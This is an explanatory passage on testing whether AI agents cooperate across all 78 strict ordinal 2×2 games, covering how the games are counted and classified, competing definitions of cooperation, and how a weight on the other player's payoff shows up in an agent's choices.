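# Testing cooperation in AI agents on all 78 ordinal 2×2 games

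## The 78 games and how they are counted

A 2×2 game models a situation in which two players each choose between two actions, and each player's result depends on both choices. The players choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other, and their choices lead to one of four outcomes. Researchers have used 2×2 games to model arms races, overfishing and climate negotiations. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both refused.

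There are infinitely many 2×2 games if payoffs can be any numbers, but only 78 different ones if each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), without ties. Tests of cooperation in AI agents mostly use the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and a few others from this set. An agent that cooperates in those games may have a stable disposition to cooperate, such as a weight that it puts on the other player's payoff, which should also show in its choices in other games. Or it may be responding to the payoffs of the famous games and behave quite differently in the rest. The set is small enough that a researcher can check by testing the agent on all 78 games.

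### The Prisoner's Dilemma in ranks

In the usual story, the police hold two prisoners apart and offer each a lighter sentence for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. Each prisoner ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst): confessing while the other stays silent (4), both staying silent (3), both confessing (2), and staying silent while the other confesses (1). In each cell of the table below, the first number is the row player's rank and the second is the column player's.

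| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A table like this, with ranks instead of amounts, describes a *strict ordinal game*. The ranks give only the order of the outcomes, so the gap between 3 and 4 could be a day in prison or ten years.

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defection is therefore a *dominant action*, meaning one that gives its player more whatever the other player does. The column player faces the same choice, so defection is dominant for that player too. Game theorists call a game *symmetric* when both players face the same choice.

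Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of actions from which neither player gains by switching alone. A player who switched to cooperation would fall from 2 to 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could rise from 3 to 4 by defecting.

The game is a dilemma because both players do better under mutual cooperation (3) than at the equilibrium (2). An outcome is *Pareto-dominated* if another outcome is better for both players. Mutual defection is the only Pareto-dominated outcome in the table, and it is the result when both players choose their dominant action.

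### From 576 tables to 78 games

A player can rank four outcomes in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so two players' rankings give 24 × 24 = 576 possible tables. Many of these tables show the same game in a different layout. Writing the Prisoner's Dilemma with defection in the top row instead of the bottom doesn't change the game, and neither does swapping the columns or exchanging the row and column players. These three changes combine into eight relabellings, including the one that changes nothing.

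Some games have fewer than eight layouts, so dividing 576 by eight gives 72, which is too low. Burnside's lemma, a standard result on counting under symmetry, gives the correct figure of 78. By this lemma, the number of distinct games is the average, over all eight relabellings, of the number of tables each one leaves unchanged.

| Relabelling | Tables left unchanged |
|---|---|
| None | 576 |
| Exchange the rows | 0 |
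| Exchange the columns | 0 |
| Exchange the rows and the columns | 0 |
| Exchange the players | 24 |
| Exchange the players, the rows and the columns | 24 |
| Exchange the players and the rows | 0 |
| Exchange the players and the columns | 0 |

Exchanging the rows, the columns or both always alters the table, since no player has two equal ranks. Exchanging the players leaves a table unchanged only if the column player's ranks mirror the row player's. There are 24 such tables, one for each order of the row player's ranks. The same reasoning gives 24 when the two rows and the two columns are also exchanged. Applying the relabelling in either of the last two entries twice exchanges both the rows and the columns, which alters every table, so applying it once must alter every table too. The count is therefore (576 + 24 + 24) / 8 = 78.

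In 48 of the tables, exchanging the players changes at most the order of the rows and columns. These tables belong to the symmetric games, which have four layouts each, so there are 48 / 4 = 12 symmetric games. The remaining 528 tables belong to asymmetric games, which have eight layouts each, so there are 528 / 8 = 66 of those. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published the count of 78, with a complete list of the games, in *A Taxonomy of 2×2 Games* in 1966, according to Williams's paper on larger games.

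Some authors count 144 games instead of 78. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* that the count depends on whether swapping the players makes a new game. If it does, only four relabellings remain, so each game has exactly four layouts and the count is 576 / 4 = 144. Camilo Moore, Germano and Nagel (2026) also get 144 in *Understanding Human Behavior via Similarity*, where they count perspectives. A *perspective* is the choice problem that one player faces. A symmetric game has one perspective and an asymmetric game has two, so the 78 games have 12 + 2 × 66 = 144. This count is more useful for testing a single agent, because an agent that has played one side of an asymmetric game has not yet faced the problem on the other side.

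Treating two layouts as one game is a convention based on payoffs. Bruns (2018) concedes in *From Tragedy to Win-win* that how a table presents the payoffs may well influence what people choose.

### Moving from game to game

*The Topology of the 2×2 Games* (2005), by David Robinson and David Goforth, added to Rapoport and Guyer's list an account of how the games are related. It treats two games as neighbours if one turns into the other when a single player swaps two adjacent ranks (1 with 2, 2 with 3, or 3 with 4). These swaps are the smallest possible changes to a player's ranking. Each player has three, so every game has six neighbours.

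Swapping payoffs 3 and 4 for both players turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into the Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together but can each be sure of a rabbit alone. Mutual cooperation is now the best outcome for each player, and exploiting a cooperator is second best. The game has two equilibria, mutual cooperation at 4, 4 and mutual defection at 2, 2. A player who expects the other to cooperate no longer gains by defecting, but cooperating alone still brings the worst outcome, so a player who doubts the other has a reason to defect.

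Swapping the payoffs 1 and 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma produces Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other to see who swerves. Mutual defection, which is the crash, is now the worst outcome for both players, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by swerving. In each of the two equilibria, one player gets 4 and the other gets 2.

Swapping each player's 2 and 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma produces Deadlock. Defection is still dominant, but each player now ranks mutual defection second-best and mutual cooperation third-best, so no other outcome is better for both players than mutual defection. An observer who saw only the players' choices could not tell which of the two games they were playing.

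Further swaps of this kind produce all 12 symmetric games. The table below lists them under the names Bruns uses. The four columns of ranks show how one player ranks the outcome of each pair of actions, with that player's own action written first. Action A is cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, but in several of the other games neither action counts as cooperation.

| Game | Other names | AA | AB | BA | BB | Ranks at equilibrium |
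|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2, 2 |
| Deadlock | Anti-Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3, 3 |
| Compromise | Anti-Chicken | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3, 3 |
| Chicken | Hawk–Dove, Snowdrift | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4, 2 or 2, 4 |
| Battle | Leader, Battle of the Sexes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4, 3 or 3, 4 |
| Hero | | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4, 3 or 3, 4 |
| Stag Hunt | | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4, 4 or 2, 2 |
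| Assurance | | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4, 4 or 3, 3 |
| Coordination | | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4, 4 or 3, 3 |
| Peace | | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4, 4 |
| Harmony | Anti-Boring | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4, 4 |
| Concord | No Conflict, Boring | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4, 4 |

Each of the moves above took two swaps, one for each player. After only the first swap, the game is asymmetric. If only one prisoner comes to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, the result is the Asymmetric Dilemma. Defection is still dominant for the other prisoner, so the first can only choose between its worst and second-worst outcomes, and both get 2 although mutual cooperation would give them 4 and 3. If only one prisoner comes to rank mutual defection worst, the result is Called Bluff, in which the player with unchanged ranks defects and gets 4, while the other gives way and gets 2. One swap towards Deadlock is enough to remove the dilemma.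 Both players still defect, but one of them now prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so mutual defection is no longer Pareto-dominated.

Bruns, who is interested in fisheries, pastures and other shared resources, reads such paths as possible reforms. A rule that makes defection less rewarding may turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, and swapping each player's two lowest-ranked outcomes then turns the Stag Hunt into Concord, where cooperation is dominant. Chicken becomes Concord with only one swap per player. Reform can stall at the games halfway along a path, because a player who already gets the best outcome in one of them has no motive to go on.

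### The 12 × 12 table

Robinson and Goforth arranged the games in a grid that they called a periodic table. Its construction relies on the fact that exchanging columns can always bring the row player's 4 into the right-hand column, and exchanging rows can always bring the column player's 4 into the top row. Each player has 24 possible rankings. Twelve of the row player's have the 4 on the right, and 12 of the column player's have the 4 at the top. If games that differ only by swapping the players are counted separately, every combination is a different game, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 games.

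The 12 patterns along each side of the table come from the 12 symmetric games. Each symmetric game is on the diagonal, where a pattern is paired with itself, and every other cell combines two different patterns. Called Bluff combines the Prisoner's Dilemma with Chicken. The Samaritan's Dilemma, which models a helper whose help encourages the other side to make less effort, combines Harmony with Chicken. Each of the 66 asymmetric games appears twice, as mirror images on opposite sides of the diagonal. Bruns names any game after its two patterns, so readers don't have to learn 66 more names.

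The grid has four layers of 36 cells, grouped by where the two players' best outcomes, the 4s, fall in the payoff table. In one layer the 4s coincide, so both players can get their best outcome at once. In another, which includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, they are diagonally opposite. In the remaining two layers, which mirror each other, the 4s share a row or a column. Swaps of 1 and 2 link the cells of a layer into tiles of four, swaps of 2 and 3 lead from one tile to another, and swaps of 3 and 4 lead to another layer.

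The grid also wraps round from top to bottom and from left to right, so Chicken and Concord are close even though they are in opposite corners. Even with the wrapping, a flat table can place only four of a game's six neighbours beside it. Camilo Moore and colleagues note, drawing on Robinson and Goforth's work, that a surface would need 37 holes to carry every link between neighbouring games without a crossing.

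### How the games divide

Exactly half of a player's 24 possible rankings give that player a dominant action. The row player has one when the same row is better in both columns. Swapping the two ranks in the left column reverses which row is better there and leaves the right column unchanged, so the swap pairs every ranking that has a dominant action with one that doesn't.

Of the 144 cells in the grid, 36 give both players a dominant action, 72 give only one player a dominant action, and 36 give neither player one. Counting each mirror pair once leaves 21, 36 and 21 games, respectively. The 57 games in the first two groups each have exactly one equilibrium, because when one player has a dominant action, the other can expect it and choose the best reply.

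A player without a dominant action wants either to match the other player's action or to differ from it. If both want to match, as in the Stag Hunt, or both want to differ, as in Chicken, the game has two equilibria. If one wants to match and the other to differ, as when a Stag Hunt player faces a Chicken player, one of them would always gain by switching actions. Such a game has no equilibrium in definite actions, only one in which both players randomise. Of the 21 games without a dominant action, 12 have two equilibria and 9 have none. *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning in language models, reports the corresponding counts for the 144 cells: 108 with one equilibrium, 18 with two and 18 with none.

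Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, divide the games by what the players want rather than what they can deduce. In a *no-conflict game*, the players share their most preferred outcome; all other games are *conflict games*. They consider conflict games harder because the players have to reach a compromise. The shared-best layer of the grid has 36 cells, 6 of them on the diagonal, so there are 6 + 30 / 2 = 21 no-conflict games and 57 conflict games.

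The split by equilibria and dominance gives the same two numbers, so the two divisions are easy to confuse. The table below shows how they overlap.

| Position of the two best outcomes | Two dominant actions | One dominant action | Two equilibria | No equilibrium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cell (no conflict) | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| Diagonally opposite cells | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
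| Same row or same column | 9 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 36 |
| **Total** | **21** | **36** | **12** | **9** | **78** |

Only six games have a dominant action for each player and an outcome that both players rank best. The Prisoner's Dilemma is in the middle row, first column, and the Stag Hunt is in the top row, third column. All nine games without an equilibrium are asymmetric, so a test limited to symmetric games includes none of them.

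If payoff ranks were assigned at random, each of the 144 cells would be equally likely, so an asymmetric game would be twice as likely as a symmetric one. On average, the Prisoner's Dilemma would occur once in 144 draws and a game with a shared best outcome once in four. Bruns takes this as a hint that social dilemmas may be rarer than the literature's focus on them suggests, but adds that how often each game occurs in practice is an empirical question.

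### Rapoport and Guyer's taxonomy and its revision

Rapoport and Guyer also sorted the 78 games by how they expected play to end and how secure that ending was. They began by assigning every game a *natural outcome*. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), a revision of the taxonomy from the psychology department of the University of Haifa, sets out their procedure as a sequence of rules, of which the first that fits applies:

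1. If both players have a dominant action, both take it.
2. If one player has a dominant action, that player takes it and the other makes the best reply.
3. If the game has a single outcome that is not Pareto-dominated, the players arrive there.
4. Otherwise each player chooses the action whose worst result is less bad, a rule known as *maximin*.

The natural outcome is then mutual defection in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock. In Chicken, maximin leads both drivers to swerve, which is not an equilibrium. The order of the rules matters in the Stag Hunt. Maximin would lead both hunters to chase rabbits, but the third rule applies first and selects the game's best outcome.

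The games fall into ten categories according to whether the natural outcome is an equilibrium, who gets their best outcome there, and whether a dissatisfied player could get the other to change actions by threatening to switch or by actually switching.

| Category | Defining features |
|---|---|
| Absolutely stable | Both players get their best outcome |
| Stable | One equilibrium; one player is dissatisfied and can do nothing about it |
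| Threat-vulnerable | As above, but the dissatisfied player can move the other by a threat |
| Force-vulnerable | As above, but the dissatisfied player can move the other by switching |
| Unstable | As above, and both the threat and the switch work |
| Strongly stable | One equilibrium; both players are dissatisfied and neither can move the other |
| Strongly stable, deficient | As above, and the equilibrium is Pareto-dominated |
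| Two equilibria, natural outcome among them | Neither equilibrium is Pareto-dominated |
| Two equilibria, natural outcome not among them | Neither equilibrium is Pareto-dominated |
| Cyclic | No equilibrium |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only game in the "strongly stable, deficient" category, but it is not the only one with a Pareto-dominated equilibrium. The Asymmetric Dilemma has one too, but there the player with a dominant action can escape it by cooperating first, because the other player then does better by cooperating as well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player cooperates first, the other still does better by defecting.

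It is more doubtful that the Stag Hunt belongs among the absolutely stable games, a question the Haifa revision addresses. Its second half classifies games by the probability a player assigns to the opponent making the same choice. In a *similarity-sensitive* game, the better action depends on that probability. The Stag Hunt is similarity-sensitive because a hunter who thinks the other is likely to choose differently does better with the rabbit, even if sharing the stag is more attractive. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also similarity-sensitive, and under this theory it is reasonable for a player to cooperate if they are confident enough that the opponent thinks alike. That reasoning is invalid in standard game theory because one prisoner's choice does not cause the other's.

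The revision also aimed to include games with ties, which Rapoport and Guyer had left out. It adds an eleventh category for games in which the rules give the players no guidance, then merges the eleven into five broad groups. Across all ordinal games, with and without ties, these groups contain 236 absolutely stable games, 98 that are stable or strongly stable, 329 without a stable ending, 61 with no natural outcome and 2 that resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma. The second of those two differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in that one player is indifferent between exploiting a cooperator and cooperating in return.

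### What the 78 games leave out

Those five groups add up to 726, the number of distinct 2×2 games when players may be indifferent between outcomes. Fraser and Kilgour enumerated them in 1986. With ties allowed, a player can order four outcomes in 75 ways instead of 24, so the number of tables rises from 576 to 5,625. The 78 strict games are about a ninth of the ordinal total. They exclude Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Each player has only two levels of payoff in that game, so no strict ranking can represent it. The nine cyclic games are similar, though, in that at every outcome at least one player would gain by switching.

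Ranks are also more detailed than some purposes require. Marris and colleagues note that a player's best replies stay the same if one adds a fixed amount to everything the player can earn against a given action of the opponent. Treating games with the same best replies as equivalent leaves 15 classes, including games with ties, which Borm had already found by a different method in 1987. These classes are too coarse for a study of cooperation. The Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock and Concord all fall into one class because each gives both players a dominant action, regardless of whether that action leads to a good or bad outcome for them.

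Ranks leave out the size of payoffs. A Stag Hunt remains a Stag Hunt when the value of the stag rises from 4 to 100, although hunting it becomes much easier to justify. Ranks also describe a single round of play, and repetition can change the game. Bruns, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, points out that the long-run results of a cooperative strategy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have the structure of a Stag Hunt.

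The set is small enough to test in full because it is restricted to two players with two actions each. Williams calculated that there are nearly two billion strict ordinal games for two players with three actions each. Three players with two actions each face eight outcomes, which each player can rank in 40,320 ways. That gives more than a trillion games, even when games that differ only in labelling are counted as one. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran their learning algorithms on all 78 two-player games but had to draw their three-player games at random.

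## What cooperation means from game to game

Testing an agent on all 78 games requires a rule for which choices count as cooperation. The rule is obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) observe in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that the social dilemmas usually studied in machine learning also have a single salient notion of cooperation. Most of the 78 games have no such notion. In Deadlock, both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In Battle, the players do well only if they choose different actions, so "both cooperate" has no sensible meaning.

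### Four definitions

One definition treats cooperation as leaving an equilibrium for an outcome that both players prefer. It needs only each player's ranking of the outcomes, because it doesn't compare one player's gain with the other's. But it applies to few games. It excludes Chicken, for example, because the driver who goes straight at an equilibrium would do worse if both swerved.

A second definition of cooperation is maximising the sum of the two payoffs. This requires payoff amounts in a common unit, since doubling one player's payoffs can change which outcome has the largest sum. If the ranks 1 to 4 serve as the amounts, three of Chicken's four outcomes tie for the largest sum, 6, so the definition doesn't identify a single cooperative outcome.

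The third is the *near-equal split*, which Camilo Moore and colleagues define as the outcome with the smallest gap between the players' payoffs among those that are not Pareto-dominated. It also requires both players' payoffs to be measured in a common unit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the restriction to undominated outcomes excludes mutual defection, which is just as equal as mutual cooperation. Some games have two near-equal splits, such as (4, 3) and (3, 4) in Battle, so Moore and colleagues distinguish two versions of the rule, one favouring the player who is choosing and one favouring the other player.

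The fourth is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Doubling one player's payoffs doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged, so the players' payoffs don't have to share a common unit. The definition does require the sizes of the gains and a payoff for failing to agree. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) use it as the mutually cooperative solution in all 144 versions of the games in *Cooperating with Machines*, with payoffs of 1 to 4. They warn that other payoffs with the same ranks can have a different solution.

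The Nash bargaining solution can also be a mixture of outcomes. Two Battle players who alternate between their equilibria average 3.5 each, for a product of 12.25, while either equilibrium alone gives 12. Crandall and colleagues describe a repeated game about sharing blocks in which an even division gives each player 18 points and an uneven one gives 40 and 10. Players who take turns getting 40 average 25 each. In a single round, they could achieve the same average in expectation only with a shared random signal, such as a coin flip that both can see.

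The table below applies the four definitions, treating ranks as payoff amounts. In the last column, failing to agree is worth zero and mixtures are left out. The game in the final row has payoffs (4, 2) (1, 4) in its first row and (2, 3) (3, 1) in its second, and has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

| Game | Better for both than an equilibrium | Largest sum | Near-equal split | Largest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
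| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Chicken | None | 3, 3 or 4, 2 or 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Deadlock | None | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Battle | None | 4, 3 or 3, 4 | 4, 3 or 3, 4 | 4, 3 or 3, 4 |
| Game with no equilibrium | None | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, all four definitions pick the same outcome. These games are therefore easy to score, but an agent's choices in them can't show which definition it follows. In Deadlock, the outcome with payoffs 3, 3 is mutual defection.

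Disagreement over what counts as cooperation can itself prevent cooperation. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two people choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the largest total payoff, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between the two gives the largest product of expected payoffs (4.5, against 4 for either concert). Each of these criteria is reasonable, and two companies could train their agents on different ones. The agents would then fail to coordinate when they met, although each was cooperative by its own standard.

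Such disputes are less common when payoffs are ranks. Six of the 78 games have two equilibria that the players rank in opposite order. In four of them, including Chicken and Battle, the two equilibria swap the players' payoffs, as in (4, 2) and (2, 4), so there is no impartial way to choose between them. In the other two, the equilibria have payoffs of (4, 3) and (2, 4), and the first has the higher sum, the higher product and the smaller gap between the players.

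### Counting the games with a better outcome for both

The first definition needs only ranks, so we can count exactly how many games meet it. Suppose a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that both players prefer. The better outcome can't be in the same row as the equilibrium, because the column player would then gain by switching alone. It can't be in the same column either, by the same argument for the row player. It must therefore be diagonally opposite, so both players have to change their actions to reach it.

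Here, D denotes the equilibrium actions and C the actions that lead to the better outcome. Each player prefers mutual C to mutual D, and mutual D to playing C alone. The only difference is where a player ranks playing D against an opponent who plays C. A player who ranks it first has the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ranking it second, third or last gives the preferences of the Stag Hunt, Assurance or Coordination, respectively.

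Each player can have any of these four patterns, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 of the 144 perspectives. For a player with the Prisoner's Dilemma pattern, D is a dominant action, so the Pareto-dominated equilibrium is the only equilibrium. At least one player has this pattern in 7 of the 16 perspectives, which belong to four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma itself and the three games in which a player with its pattern is paired with a player who has one of the other patterns. The remaining 9 perspectives belong to six games in which both playing C is also an equilibrium, and both players prefer it to the other equilibrium.

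In 4 of the 78 games, the only equilibrium is Pareto-dominated, so at least one player has to give up a gain for the better outcome to last. Another 6 games have two equilibria that both players rank in the same order, and in these a completely selfish player will choose C if they expect the other to do so. A player who cooperates in the Stag Hunt may therefore be confident in the other player without caring about them.

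In the other 68 games, no pure-strategy equilibrium is worse for both players than some other outcome. But players in many of those games can still help or harm each other, so a measure of cooperation for all 78 games has to capture this too.

### A weight on the other player's payoff

A simple candidate is an agent that values its own payoff plus θ times the other player's. At θ = 0 the agent is selfish, at θ = 1 it counts both players equally, and below zero it wants the other player to do badly. Its choices also depend on what it expects the other player to do. The simplest assumption is that it considers each of the other player's actions equally likely. A selfish agent with this expectation follows *level-1 play*, which means choosing the action that does best against an opponent who picks at random.

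The calculations from here on treat ranks as amounts, so the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gets 3 or 1, a total of 4, while the other player gets 3 or 4, a total of 7. A defector's totals are 6 for itself and 3 for the other player. The agent cooperates if 4 + 7θ is greater than 6 + 3θ, which means θ exceeds 0.5. The same calculation gives the thresholds below, where A is the action called cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

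| Game | Own total, A / B | Other's total, A / B | Agent chooses A if θ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 7 / 3 | 6 / 4 | −2 |
| Concord | 6 / 4 | 7 / 3 | −0.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 / 5 | 7 / 3 | 0 |
| Chicken | 5 / 5 | 7 / 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 / 6 | 7 / 3 | 0.5 |
| Deadlock | 3 / 7 | 6 / 4 | 2 |

In Harmony, even an agent that mildly dislikes the other player chooses A. In Deadlock, an agent chooses A only if it cares more than twice as much about the other player as about itself. Two such agents would get 2 each, while two selfish agents would get 3 each.

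Few other thresholds are possible. The agent's four ranks add up to 10, and the two ranks in any row add up to between 3 and 7, so the difference between the row totals is 0, 2 or 4. The same is true of the other player's ranks. The threshold is the ratio of the two differences, so any finite, nonzero threshold must be ±0.5, ±1 or ±2. Counting all combinations gives the following distribution over the 144 perspectives.

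| Threshold for θ | Perspectives |
|---|---|
| −2 | 8 |
| −1 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 8 |
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 |
| None: θ makes no difference | 48 |

In the last group, both actions give the other player the same total. The agent's own payoff breaks the tie in 32 of these perspectives, and in the other 16 the agent's own totals are also tied.

A *full sweep*, in which one agent plays all 144 perspectives, therefore sorts agents into only eight ranges of θ. An agent with a weight of 0.6 and one with 0.9 would make the same choice in every game. The sweep still distinguishes more ranges than the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, which together distinguish three: below 0, from 0 to 0.5, and above 0.5.

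Adding the rest of the symmetric games doesn't fill the gap at 1, because a threshold of ±1 in a symmetric game would require a player to rank two outcomes equally. Only asymmetric games can separate an agent that gives the other player a little over half the weight it gives itself from one that gives the other player more weight than itself. For example, when a player with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs meets one with Assurance payoffs, the first player cooperates only if θ exceeds 1.

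Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, used a similar threshold to describe games instead of players. They add a fraction α of the players' total payoff to each player's payoff and find the smallest α at which an outcome with the largest total becomes an equilibrium. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, this α is 1. An agent with a given α behaves like one with θ = α / (1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to the 0.5 in the table. They also derive a general formula for Prisoner's Dilemmas in which cooperating lowers one player's payoff by c and raises the other's by b. For two players, it implies that θ must be at least c / b.

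The level is zero for Battle of the Sexes, where the equilibria already have the largest total payoff. It is infinite for Matching Pennies, where every outcome has the same total, so adding a share of that total to each player's payoff cannot create an equilibrium. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) calls the same quantity the altruism level and describes it as the incentive a selfish person needs to cooperate. The level is also zero for the Stag Hunt, even though players can end up at the equilibrium with the smaller total, because the measure requires only that some equilibrium has the largest total.

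### What the agent expects

The thresholds in the table depend on the assumption that the other player chooses at random. In Stag Hunt, a player who is sure that the other will cooperate also cooperates if θ exceeds −1/3, as it does for every selfish player. A player who is sure that the other will defect cooperates only if θ exceeds 1. In Chicken, these two thresholds are swapped. A single choice in either game could therefore result from many combinations of concern for the other player and expectations about what that player will do.

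The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this problem when the ranks are treated as payoff amounts, because the threshold is 0.5 whatever the agent expects the other player to do. This result depends on the ranks being evenly spaced. With the traditional payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the threshold is 0.25 for an agent that expects defection and about 0.67 for one that expects cooperation.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, discuss why it is hard to infer a language model's motives from its choices. A model may cooperate because it cares about the other player, hopes for a return in later rounds, or is mistaken about what the other player will do. A choice that looks selfish may come from poor planning. To remove uncertainty about the model's expectations, they tell it the rule its partner follows.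 This works with a scripted partner, but if the partner is free to choose, a researcher has to measure or model the agent's expectations.

### Two agents that the famous games can't separate

Even with expectations settled, θ may be the wrong thing to measure. One agent might aim for the outcome with the largest sum, and another for the near-equal split. Both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In Chicken, the near-equal splitter swerves, but three outcomes tie for the largest sum, so either action is consistent with the sum-maximiser's rule. The two agents act differently in the game below, the last in the table of definitions.

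| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 3 | 3, 1 |

The top-left outcome, (4, 2), has the largest sum, 6, so a sum-maximiser in the row player's position chooses the top row. A near-equal splitter excludes (3, 1) because (4, 2) Pareto-dominates it. Of the other three outcomes, (2, 3) has the smallest gap between the two payoffs, so the splitter chooses the bottom row, giving up 2 of its own payoff to raise the other player's by 1.

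Across all 24 ways of pairing the row player's ranks with the column player's, the two rules aim for different outcomes in only 6 of the 78 games. All six contain the four outcomes in this table, or their mirror images, in different positions. This difference in aim leads to a different action in 8 of the 144 perspectives. A test can easily miss all eight because none of them is in a symmetric game.

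No value of θ reproduces the near-equal splitter's choices. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma would require a weight above 0.5, but in this game any agent with a positive weight that expects random play chooses the top row. A researcher who fitted only θ would find the splitter inconsistent, although it follows a fixed rule. The same problem may arise with people, because Camilo Moore and colleagues found that many of them combine the near-equal split with level-1 play.

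### Social value orientation

Psychologists have a measure much like θ for people, called *social value orientation*, which is the weight a person gives to their own and others' outcomes when the outcomes depend on both. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) compares the two most widely used ways of measuring it. In both, the participant divides points or money between themselves and another person. The other person makes no choice, so this is not a strategic game, and the participant's expectations about the other person's behaviour play no part.

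The Triple Dominance Measure has nine items with three options each. In one item, the options are 480 for each person (prosocial), 540 for oneself and 280 for the other (individualistic), or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other (competitive). The measure classifies people as one of these types if they choose that type of option on at least six items. For someone with a fixed θ, the prosocial option in this example is best if θ is above 0.3, and the competitive option is best if θ is below −0.3.

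The Slider Measure has six main items, each offering nine ways to divide payoffs between oneself and another person. It converts a person's average choices into an angle, where 0° means caring only about one's own payoff and 45° means caring equally about both. People above 22.45° count as prosocial, those below −12.04° as competitive, and those in between as individualistic. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) also gives a cut-off of 57.15° for altruists, who put the other person first. If we take the tangent of the angle as a rough estimate of θ, the prosocial range runs from about 0.4 to 1.5. The Prisoner's Dilemma threshold of 0.5 is near the bottom of that range, so most prosocial people should cooperate in that game.

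Orientation predicts behaviour in social dilemmas. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review, cites a meta-analysis in which 81 of 82 papers found that prosocial people cooperated more than others. The review also reports that others cooperate about as much as prosocial people when they have economic incentives to cooperate. A fixed weight on other people's payoffs implies this result, because an incentive lowers the weight needed for cooperation until even people with little concern for others exceed it.

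The prosocial category has the same ambiguity as the famous games. Liu and colleagues define the orientation as wanting both a large joint outcome and a small difference between the two people's outcomes. Of the three options, 480 each has both the largest sum and the most equal split. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* explains that the Slider Measure's nine further items show how far a prosocial person is minimising inequality or maximising the joint payoff.

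Liu and colleagues' own study, with 8,021 participants from 31 countries and regions, examines a similar confusion between competitors and individualists. The two measures often classify the same person differently, and about a third of the mismatch arises because the Slider Measure classifies fewer people as competitors. Many of its items have no competitive option. In items where one option served both competitive and individualistic aims, competitors tended to choose as individualists did. Choices can reveal a person's orientation only when the options distinguish it from other orientations. The Prisoner's Dilemma can't separate competitors from individualists either, because both defect.

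Researchers have also begun to give orientations to language models. The 2025 simulation study did so in the survival game Port of Mars, where models with selfish orientations asked for more than they offered in trades far more often than prosocial models did. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) applies the idea to a dilemma played over several steps. In both cases the researchers assigned the orientations, so the results concern how well a model acts out an orientation, not whether it has one without being told.

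### Disposition or response to payoffs

One might object that the contrast between having a disposition and responding to payoffs is false, because every disposition responds to payoffs. An agent with θ = 0.3 cooperates in the Stag Hunt and defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the payoffs differ, while its concern for the other player stays the same. Selfish level-1 play is also a stable disposition, with a weight of zero.

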